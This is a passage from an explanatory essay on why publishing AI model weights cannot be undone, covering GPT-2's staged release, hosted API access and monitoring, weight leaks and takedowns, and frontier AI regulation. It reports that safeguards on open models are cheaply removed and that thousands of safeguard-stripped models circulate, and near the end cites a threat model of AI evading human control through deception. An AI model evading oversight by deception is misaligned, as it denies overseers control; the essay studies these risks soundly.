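People who accepted this still disagreed about whether the delay was worthwhile. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Cohen's view that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for staged release to help much, but thought the approach might set a useful precedent. These views are compatible, because a delay that fails to contain one model can still teach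 developers how to handle the next.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replica as proof that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. That is correct, but it does not show that any malicious actor did. The students had a sponsor, which a spammer would have found harder to get, and until August an unskilled person had nothing comparable to download. Withholding the weights therefore gave six months of protection against amateurs, a modest benefit but more than critics such as Anandkumar acknowledged.

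By November, OpenAI itself had conceded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI labs talk to one another more about unpublished work, because the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what other labs do.

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. Willison put the cost at about $20 in June 2024, but he did not specify which of GPT-2's four sizes he meant, so an exact comparison with the students' $50,000 is impossible. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, which gwern.net's *‘GPT-2’ directory* lists as "The Best ChatGPT That $100 Can Buy". At such prices, withholding a GPT-2-class model would protect almost nobody. The irreversibility of the release also no longer matters much, because even if OpenAI could recall every copy of GPT-2, someone could train a substitute for less than the price of a phone.

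### From one model to norms for publishing

While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, other researchers began to ask what the case implied for AI research in general. Unlike OpenAI, they said explicitly that a release cannot be undone, but they drew cautious conclusions from this.

In July 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that "increased access to technology cannot generally be undone" and called this the "access ratchet", after the tool that turns in only one direction. They described access as a matter of degree. Before a new ability does sustained harm, malicious people have to hear of it, be able to use it and find it worthwhile. Face2Face, a system that changes a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years, but nobody had made it into an easy-to-use product, so misuse was much less likely. By this reasoning, publishing weights that only an expert can run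 increases access less than opening a website that anyone can use, though neither step is easy to reverse.

Ovadya and Whittlestone recognised that some groups will ignore any agreement to hold back dangerous work and gain an advantage by doing so, which they called the defector problem. Delay could still slow the ratchet and give society time to build defences. They therefore offered researchers options for what to release, when, and to whom, rather than concluding that dangerous work should be withheld for good. One option was to wait until someone else publishes the same technology, much as Grover's developers did with their largest model. Their list of things a researcher might release includes trained models, alongside source code, training data, papers and ideas for harmful uses.

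The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof came closer to the later argument about weights. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) writes that researchers can always release their work later, "but, once released, it cannot be reined in". She thought this favoured nondisclosure, given that nobody can predict every misuse. But applying the argument strictly, she added, would also hold back useful technology, since almost any research might turn out to be harmful. She called this "Pandora's Box paralysis".

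She proposed weighing finality against other considerations. Her ten factors include how long a harm would last, whether anyone could limit or reverse it, and what society loses if the research stays private. This separates the permanence of a release from the permanence of its effects. She also saw that a company might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. She argued that the company should disclose what its system can do and why it is withholding it, so that outsiders can judge the reasons.

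Crootof's article appeared on 24 October 2019, less than two weeks before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. She thanks Brundage and Clark for conversations that informed it, and Solaiman and colleagues thank her for comments on their report. OpenAI's policy staff therefore very probably knew the argument that a release cannot be undone by November. They may have left it out because it did not help them explain a release, or because so many replicas existed by then that it no longer seemed to apply.

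In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019, revised January 2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe shifted attention from the finality of publication to its consequences, asking whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing independently. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers cannot assume the same of their own work. On this approach, permanence alone favours neither attackers nor defenders, because a publication is equally permanent whichever group it mainly helps.

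The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI and other AI companies, tried to turn the discussion into shared practice. At a dinner it organised with OpenAI in March 2019, researchers and managers disagreed about whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. Salesforce consulted the Partnership's staff before releasing CTRL. The project led to a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which made six recommendations. The Partnership took as models biosecurity and cybersecurity, whose researchers routinely handle information that could cause harm. Advice about what to do before publishing is especially valuable if a publication cannot be withdrawn, but the Partnership addressed its advice to AI research as a whole and did not single out trained weights for a stricter rule.

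## How did hosted access become the alternative to releasing weights?

Most of the argument over GPT-2 was about when OpenAI should publish it. With GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, the company decided not to publish the weights at all. In June 2020 it began letting approved customers use the model through an API, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. In the announcement, OpenAI said that a developer can change who has access to a hosted model but not to a published one, a reason missing from its 2019 explanations.

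### The API announcement

OpenAI (2020) attached a list of questions and answers to the announcement and updated the page that September. In the list, it gave three reasons for choosing an API over open-sourcing the models.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of releasing the weights. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies had the expertise and hardware to use the weights, and OpenAI hoped an API would open the technology to smaller ones. Third, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with its models, so "it feels inherently safer" to begin with an API and widen access gradually than to release a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

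The point about cost has held up least well. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and few organisations could run it in 2020, but by 2025 a single graphics processor could run OpenAI's own 116.8-billion-parameter model. Cheaper hardware does not weaken the point about misuse. When OpenAI (2024) recounted this history in a comment to the NTIA, it quoted the reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about cost.

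Staged release had let OpenAI control only the versions it had not yet published, so the choice was between releasing early and releasing late. An API let it control the version people were already using, so the choice became whether to keep the ability to revoke access. OpenAI also applied this reasoning to GPT-2, writing on its 2020 page that malicious use had been a key concern with that model and "is difficult to prevent once a model is open sourced". An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin described the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

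The invented model from the discussion of staged release, which would probably do modest good but might do great harm, can also illustrate the benefit of hosting a model before releasing its weights. Publishing the weights at once had an expected value of minus 26.4 units, and waiting nine months had an expected value of 13.5. Suppose the developer instead hosts the model for the first month, during which it can do as much harm as before but only 70% as much good, and then publishes the weights if nothing has gone wrong. The expected value rises to 19.3, almost as high as the 19.6 for a developer that could recall its weights. But this assumes that a month of hosted use reveals what people would do with the weights, which is doubtful because API customers cannot remove the safeguards as easily.

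Hosting achieves little if people can download an equivalent model elsewhere. Other groups took about six months to publish an equivalent of GPT-2. Training GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing power, and Shevlane argues that this requirement slowed replication enough for the API to work as a means of control. Meta's OPT-175B, a downloadable model with as many parameters as GPT-3, appeared in May 2022, almost two years after the API.

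### Structured access

At first, some researchers did not count an API as a release. A 2021 Stanford report on foundation models listed GPT-3 among the models that "are not released at all". In a reply, *Beyond “Release” vs. “Not Release”* (2021), Girish Sastry, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, objected to treating release as a yes-or-no choice. He described cloud APIs as one option in a large and mostly unexplored range, and wanted academics to help design others.

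Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) gave hosted access a name and a theory. Until then, the debate on publication norms had treated an AI model as information, and asked which parts of it to disclose and to whom. Someone who gives away information cannot take it back, and the recipient can easily pass it on. Shevlane proposed treating the model as a tool that people can use without possessing it. The developer then has to restrict what people do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it, since otherwise they could remove the restrictions.

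A provider that hosts a model can limit how it is used, as OpenAI did with its API. The company reviewed every application before it went live, and asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its maker would deal with misuse. It was especially wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it prohibited some uses, such as targeted political advertising. A provider can enforce such rules because every request passes through its computers, whereas a user who downloads the model controls the code that runs it and can ignore the rules. According to Shevlane's thesis, a further advantage over staged release is that a provider can refuse one risky application without withholding the model from everyone else.

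A provider can also scan the text going into and out of a hosted model to find customers who break the rules. A downloaded copy can run without sending anything back to its developer. Monitoring reduces privacy, though, because the provider can also read the requests of customers who follow the rules.

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects the power to withdraw access with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. If a hosted model proves seriously harmful, the developer can withdraw it or narrow its scope. Shevlane hoped researchers could come to understand a model "before the proliferation of the model around the world has become irreversible". When a developer publishes the weights, copies of the model spread before evidence of its effects comes in.

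Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce or block access. A developer that hosts its model may still have strong reasons not to withdraw it. Companies had built GPT-3 into their own products, so withdrawing it would have broken those products and cost OpenAI income.

### Where control ends

In February 2023 Solaiman, who had led the report on GPT-2's release and had since moved to Hugging Face, arranged the options for releasing a model along a gradient of six levels. She uses "hosted access" more narrowly than usual, since she lists APIs separately. She does not say at which level a release becomes irreversible, but this follows from her descriptions and is shown in the last column of the table.

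| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | Access that grows in steps | GPT-2 | It depends on what each step hands over |
| Hosted | A simple interface, such as a website | ChatGPT | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes |
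| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM | No |

A developer can withdraw a model offered through an API, but loses that control once the weights can be downloaded. Going from downloadable to fully open matters a great deal to researchers, who gain the training data and code, but by then the model can no longer be withdrawn. Staged release fits awkwardly among the other levels because it is a schedule rather than a type of access. Its steps are reversible when the developer gradually expands access to a hosted model, but not when each step publishes weights.

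At most of these levels, the developer can also limit access to people it has approved, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating a hosted model lets the developer revoke access later. For a download, she considers gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things with one another and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they are passing on the weights. She still thinks gating is worth having as a barrier. The barrier weakens as the developer approves more people. If a developer approves 1,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing on the file, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. Meta gated the download of LLaMA, and the weights leaked within weeks.

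Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) suggest in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that developers could let researchers study weights on machines the developer controls, without giving them a copy. A release becomes irreversible when a copy leaves those machines, which can happen long after outsiders first inspect the weights.

### What OpenAI saw through the API

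In 2019 OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by reading public forums. With GPT-3 it could watch what customers did. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that in under two years the company detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not foreseen or had expected to be rare. It had prepared for political disinformation and for malware written with Codex, its code-writing model, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people role-playing racist fantasies.

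OpenAI capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and staff came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. A developer that had published its weights could have discovered this only by chance, and could not have changed the precautions for people who already had the model.

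This is OpenAI's account of its own service. It does not include the total number of users, a breakdown of the cases or an estimate of how many abusers OpenAI missed, though the company said it was exploring ways to share statistics. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act on some misuse for which it had no clear policy. The account is good evidence that hosting lets a developer learn and respond, but it cannot show how much harm this prevented. OpenAI wrote that different ways of deploying models could be valuable in some cases, and it did not claim that everyone should follow its example.

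OpenAI and Microsoft found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to support their operations, and disrupted them. In a March 2024 comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), OpenAI said the disruption "would not have been possible" if the models' weights had been widely available, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

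That is true of these accounts and models, but it is unclear how much the hackers lost, because they could turn to other tools, including models with public weights. OpenAI said in the same comment that the difference in control had had "limited consequences" so far, since even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. It also expected the frontier capabilities of the time to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did, and urged governments to strengthen defences before then. On this view, hosting delays the spread of dangerous abilities, much as withholding GPT-2 had, but also lets the developer monitor use and intervene in the meantime.

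### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI began in July 2020, a month after the API launched, as an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Connor Leahy, one of its three founders, had kept his copy of GPT-2 private a year earlier to support safety norms. According to EleutherAI's own history, the group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in early 2022 and was for a while the largest open-source language model, though with about 20 billion parameters it was a ninth of GPT-3's size.

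In a blog post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, EleutherAI argued for releasing weights partly because it took the dangers of AI very seriously. It said that some safety research, especially the study of a model's inner workings, requires the weights, and that some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had not led to a takeover by a malicious AI, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". Researchers could therefore use them to prepare for models that might be.

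EleutherAI's second argument was that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple it was to build such a model. Well-funded groups in several countries were already building them. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought those actors could train or obtain a model anyway. Leahy was blunter in an interview with Shevlane, calling GPT-3 "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done". He meant that it had persuaded the field to build ever larger models.

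EleutherAI also argued that society's defences against manipulation needed repair whether or not language models were public. It thought commercial APIs had "many of the hallmarks of security theatre", letting companies claim credit for safety with little effort while troll farms and recommendation algorithms did greater damage.

EleutherAI's argument about the paper also relies on irreversibility. Nobody could unpublish the idea behind GPT-3, so withholding one set of weights would protect little. This is largely right if almost all the harm comes from states and rich organisations, but the post offers no evidence for its 99% figures, and the spammers OpenAI was catching could hardly have trained a GPT-3 of their own. The absence of a takeover by GPT-3 is also limited reassurance. It is some evidence about what the model might do by itself, but little evidence about how people would misuse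 public weights, because OpenAI supervised GPT-3's users.

EleutherAI also said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system was capable of. This concedes a good deal to opponents of release, since EleutherAI was prepared to make an irreversible release only after others had built and used a comparable model.

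Defenders of structured access answered the argument that research required public weights by promising deeper access. Shevlane pointed to studies of GPT-3's biases and truthfulness that had needed only the API, to which OpenAI had since added fine-tuning. He proposed that researchers send in code to run on a model and get back the results, as some already do with confidential health records. He also proposed that labs share versions saved during training. Sastry had made a similar proposal, but warned that exposing more of a model's internals might make it easier to steal. Most of this was still a plan in 2022, and until providers built it, EleutherAI was right that much of the research on models' inner workings required public weights.

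### Safety as a cover for profit

On the day the API launched, Fortune (2020) warned that AI researchers might accuse OpenAI of "selling out". The suspicion grew that September, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company. VentureBeat described the deal as a further restriction on access. The license is hard to explain as a safety measure, but OpenAI's mandatory review of customers' applications suggests that revenue was not its only motive. The review may also have protected the company's reputation.

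The objection grew louder in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, architecture or training data. Its technical report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". In *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, Mollman (2023) collected the reactions, including suggestions that the company rename itself ClosedAI. He quoted an interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said of its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever expected future models to make it easy to cause great harm, but he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Mollman added another possible motive, the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data.

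Sutskever's remarks support the charge on GPT-4's secrecy. But they concern technical details as well as weights, and he argued from the power of future models without mentioning that a release cannot be undone. Some of the critics had interests of their own. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, a competitor whose image generator was public, and offered to match the salaries of OpenAI staff who came to work on open-source projects.

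If GPT-4's weights became public, nobody could recall them, so that argument for withholding them is sound even if OpenAI profits from it. A company's motive matters more for judgments that outsiders cannot check, such as how dangerous a model is and whether the company would really withdraw it. It is hard to infer the motive from which models a company withholds, because its most capable models tend to be both the riskiest to publish and the most profitable to keep private. Either caution or commercial interest would explain Solaiman's finding that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released openly, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed.

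OpenAI replied in 2022 that safety and profit often go together. Its customers strongly preferred models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which it had originally developed for safety research. It granted that safety and profit would sometimes conflict, for example when testing a powerful model delayed its sale. It promised to keep investing in safety even then, though outsiders had no way to enforce the promise.

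Sutskever had predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI sold through its API. In the model card, OpenAI still treated release as irreversible, warning that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that it would be unable to add safeguards "or to revoke access".

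### Who decides

Hosting gives even a well-meaning provider power over users. The provider can revoke access, which makes hosting safer but also makes users dependent on the host. Solaiman weighs this power against the control of risk throughout her paper. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and if they also decide who may use them, they shape what others can study and build. Most of these companies are in Western countries, but people everywhere use their systems and are subject to their judgments about what a model should refuse. The line between safety and interference is often unclear. For example, blocking access in a war zone may stop people from generating disinformation, but it also cuts off everyone else there.

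People who can run published weights don't depend on a provider to host the model. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, in a statement to a US Senate forum, rejected the idea that scale had made open-source researchers irrelevant and credited them with key advances in training and design. But publishing weights does less to address the cost of training, since a group that adapts a published model still relies on someone having paid to train it.

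Defenders of hosting mostly accepted the worry about power and proposed putting outsiders in charge of access. Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit, and that governments might eventually ban some uses and require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. Hosting gives a regulator an identifiable company to deal with instead of thousands of private copies.

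Liang and colleagues observed that each developer was setting its own policy, from EleutherAI's open releases to Google's practice of publishing only papers about its largest models. They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. Researchers would apply for a particular kind of access to a particular model, and at least three reviewers would assess each request. Liang and colleagues expected shared norms to emerge from these decisions. In their view, democratising AI meant governing it collectively, which need not mean letting everyone download it. But the board would have dealt only with research access, and it could only make recommendations, leaving the final decision to the developer.

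## What happened when weights leaked or were withdrawn?

Hosting a model gives its developer control only while nobody else has the weights, and vetting researchers helps only if they don't share the files. In 2022 and 2023, people leaked the weights of two well-known models whose developers had restricted access to them. Other developers published weights and then removed them. These cases test the claim that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If every public copy of a popular model had disappeared after a takedown, that would count against the claim.

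### A leak ahead of a planned release

In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages. It first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began and concludes that staged releases need protection against leaks. Since Stability AI had planned to publish the weights anyway, it mainly lost control of the date, along with anything it might have learned from a longer hosted phase.

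Later that year, Runway, a company that had helped to create Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had asked for its removal and called it a leak of the company's intellectual property. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then dropped the request.

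A commenter in the same discussion thought that Stability AI had no case because the licence for the earlier versions gave everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model and anything derived from it. Runway had developed version 1.5 from those versions. If the commenter read the licence correctly, a developer that publishes a model under such a licence gives up both the legal and the technical means of recalling it.

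### GPT-4chan and its host

On 3 June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher presented GPT-4chan, a language model he had made by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and other hateful content. The Gradient (2022) reports that his bots had posed as people on the board and written over 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the page.

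Hugging Face first disabled the tool for trying the model but left the files available for download. In a discussion titled *Decision to Post*, chief executive Clément Delangue called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he thought the model could help researchers study text like 4chan's, provided Kilcher warned clearly about its limitations. A commenter replied that the files were more dangerous than the tool, because someone who had them could generate far more posts automatically. Others wanted Hugging Face to take the files down until it could restrict downloads.

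The company instead quickly released a feature that limited who could download the model, and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and several were offering copies elsewhere. When a user complained in the discussion that the model no longer loaded, another replied with a link to a copy on the Internet Archive. The archive's record for Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022) is dated 7 June, four days after the video.

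Hugging Face had left the files available while it debated and built its new feature, so the restriction did not affect people who already had them. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later said the company should probably have asked Kilcher to delay the release until it had stronger protections. The Gradient's commentary adds that Kilcher could have sent the model only to researchers who emailed him, as he did with the records of his bots' conversations.

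Kilcher argued in his defence that nobody had named a concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J, both of which were public. The Gradient answered that GPT-4chan saved people the work of adapting those models. Both points concern marginal risk, and both have some force. Even after a complete recall of GPT-4chan, anyone with the skill and time could still have fine-tuned GPT-J in the same way.

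### Meta's takedown notices

Of these developers, Meta tried hardest to get copies removed. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The code for running them was public, but researchers had to apply for the weights. Meta decided on applications case by case, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the leak came a week after Meta began to receive applications for access. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The same day, someone proposed adding the torrent link to the documentation on Meta's GitHub page.

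VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the company still believed its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the model, and Hugging Face complied. Delangue also warned users not to upload the weights. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a program that downloaded LLaMA from another site. Meta's agent stated that most or all of other users' copies of the project were also infringing, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network.

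Both hosts cooperated quickly, and Meta's notices made LLaMA harder to find on two of the sites where developers would look first. But the GitHub repositories held a tool for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. The torrent did not depend on either host, so anyone who already had the link could still download the weights.

Researchers at Stanford University adapted the smallest version of LLaMA into a model called Alpaca and put it online as a demonstration chatbot. They soon took the demonstration down because of its false answers and rising costs. The public could no longer use Stanford's chatbot, but the withdrawal had no effect on copies of LLaMA.

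### What two senators made of the leak

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They argued that a developer can respond to abuse of a centralised model, but that a model anyone can download "will always be available to bad actors".

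The senators also thought Meta should have known that a model with so little protection would spread widely, so they put "leak" in quotation marks. In their view, Meta should have assessed the risks of a public release even though it meant to give the weights only to researchers. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or in a restricted environment on Meta's own machines.

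Their point about foresight is persuasive, because Stable Diffusion had leaked the year before and Solaiman had warned that gating is unreliable for downloads. Their evidence of harm was weaker. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and found it "easy to imagine" that spammers and cybercriminals would adopt it.

They also compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note that pretended to come from someone's son and asked for money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote the note. Meta had released LLaMA without the further training that teaches a chatbot which requests to decline, so users had no safeguard to remove. Meta also could not add one to the copies already in circulation.

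Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that openness helps outsiders find flaws, permits research that closed systems make difficult, and keeps a few companies from dominating the field. They conceded that people had misused ChatGPT for malware and fraud, and they claimed an advantage for centralised control only "at this stage of technology's development". Experts quoted by VentureBeat still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

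The senators treated the leak almost as if it had been a release. In either case, the developer cannot retrieve the copies. But a leak is a failure of storage or vetting, and it gives little guidance on whether a developer should publish weights after considering the benefits and risks. Meta could also tell hosts that every public copy of LLaMA was unauthorised, which a developer that has published a model under an irrevocable licence cannot do. This gave hosts a reason to remove the copies and probably deterred law-abiding companies from building on the model.

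The LLaMA leak was something between a theft and a release, because Meta had chosen to send the files to people outside the company. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can still suffer a leak, but it does not have to rely on every approved researcher to keep them private.

### Withdrawals since 2024

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, almost two years after publishing it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train the model, contained links to child sexual abuse material. It had also called this version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway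 why the model was still public, and the company took it down days later. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 soon appeared on the same site, Hugging Face. Comfy-Org, which makes software for running image generators, uploaded one that its *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes as an exact duplicate. In the forum post *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help because the original page had disappeared, and another user recommended a copy with the same content. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, also hosted the model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

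This is a weaker test of recall than LLaMA, since Runway deleted its own page but is not known to have pursued the copies, which the licence probably allowed. Microsoft's withdrawals of WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice were similar in that respect. The five cases differ greatly in how long the model was publicly available before someone began to remove it:

| Model | Who acted | Time before the first removal | What remained available |
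|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 2 (2024) | Microsoft | A few hours | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| LLaMA (2023) | Meta, through notices to hosts | Three days after the torrent appeared | The torrent |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Hugging Face | Days | Copies on other sites |
| VibeVoice (2025) | Microsoft | At most 11 days | A volunteer's copies |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Runway | Almost two years | Copies on the same host |

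Public copies survived even when developers acted within hours. 404 Media concluded that WizardLM 2 "effectively can never be removed from the internet". These cases attracted attention, however. If a developer deletes a model that few people wanted, every public copy may well disappear without anyone reporting it. The record therefore supports a narrower claim, that developers cannot recall models that a reasonable number of people want to keep. Those probably include models that are useful for serious misuse.

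Some people now copy models before anyone has withdrawn them. A volunteer account on Hugging Face, *backups*, held 15 models in 2025, including a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters. Its description asks Hugging Face not to delete the account, since copies on a commercial site last only as long as the host allows them. Pirate Face, a newer site, avoids that dependence by distributing models as torrents. Its page *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* says that they "can never be taken down". This is exaggerated, because a torrent works only while at least one person is still sharing the file.

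When one host bans models, users can also move them to another. In 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses, which people had used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The payment processors' pressure cleared the models from Civitai but affected only that host.

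By contrast, the US government needed only one company's cooperation to have two hosted models withdrawn in June 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models, came off the market at the government's request shortly after their launch.

### Safeguards in copies that stay public

If copies of a model stay in circulation, the risk they pose depends heavily on whether their safeguards last. Research on open models in 2023 found that people could remove these safeguards cheaply. Seger and colleagues wrote that year that no method reliably prevented this. They concluded that developers testing a model cannot assume that its safe behavior under restricted access will continue once outsiders can modify it.

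The problem remained unsolved in March 2026, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) still described the field in terms of its open problems. Researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper, so this view was not limited to people opposed to release.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. By November, it had removed one model that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Uploaders choose these labels, and the count does not measure how many people use the models or for what. Still, it shows that modified versions are common and easy to find, even for people who could not have made them.

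Because published weights cannot be recalled, any safeguard meant to survive modification also has to meet a higher standard. A safeguard on a hosted model only has to hold until the developer can replace it, while one in published weights has to withstand every method people invent for as long as they keep the file. Resisting all the attacks known on the day of release would be a real achievement, but it would not show whether the safeguard will resist attacks invented the following year. If researchers built one that lasted, the developer would still be unable to recall the model, but would have much less reason to want to.

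Developers can also try to keep harmful material out of the training data. LAION took its index offline after Stanford's report and, eight months later, published a cleaned version without more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse imagery. The cleaned version helps only with models trained afterwards. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" already trained on the old version from distribution.

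### What a takedown can achieve

Thiel's request makes sense even though withdrawing a model cannot remove every copy. Many people will not look for a model once its usual page is gone, and some who do will give up or distrust an unofficial copy. A takedown also breaks programs that download the model automatically from its old address. These obstacles deter casual users but matter little to someone who saved the files beforehand, as one user in the GPT-4chan discussion was glad to have done.

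Models can also fall out of use when better ones appear. Llama 2 came out less than five months after the LLaMA torrent and gave most people a reason to stop looking for the leaked model, which Meta's notices had not done. Comfy-Org calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 several generations out of date and keeps it partly for testing older models.

But people can take a long time to stop using an old model. After Runway's withdrawal, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million beside the main community copy, which by the site's convention is the number of downloads in a month. Automated programs can account for many downloads, so the number of users was probably far smaller, but the model had plainly not disappeared. It was also only lightly filtered, and better image quality will not draw people away from an old model if they chose it for images that newer versions do not produce.

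## How did the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation use the argument?

In July 2023, between the LLaMA leak and the US executive order of that October, 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments regulate the most capable AI models from training onwards (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They knew the earlier debate well. One of them, Miles Brundage, had worked on the release of GPT-2, and they thanked Crootof, Shevlane and Solaiman for comments. They rely on the fact that a release cannot be undone, but they don't treat it as a separate problem and mention it mainly in two footnotes and one item on a list of safety practices.

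In "Frontier AI Regulation", Markus Anderljung and his colleagues used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Their examples include letting a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. They did not think that any model in use in 2023 had such abilities. But nobody could reliably predict when the abilities would appear, so they wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of models might have them. Their case for regulation therefore rests on a forecast rather than on harm from earlier releases.

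### Three problems

A developer can train a model with a dangerous ability without intending to or noticing. Anderljung and colleagues call this the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its performance on a particular task, such as unscrambling words, can jump. Some researchers attribute these jumps to scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual progress. Anderljung and colleagues reply that exact success is often what matters, for example in mathematics.

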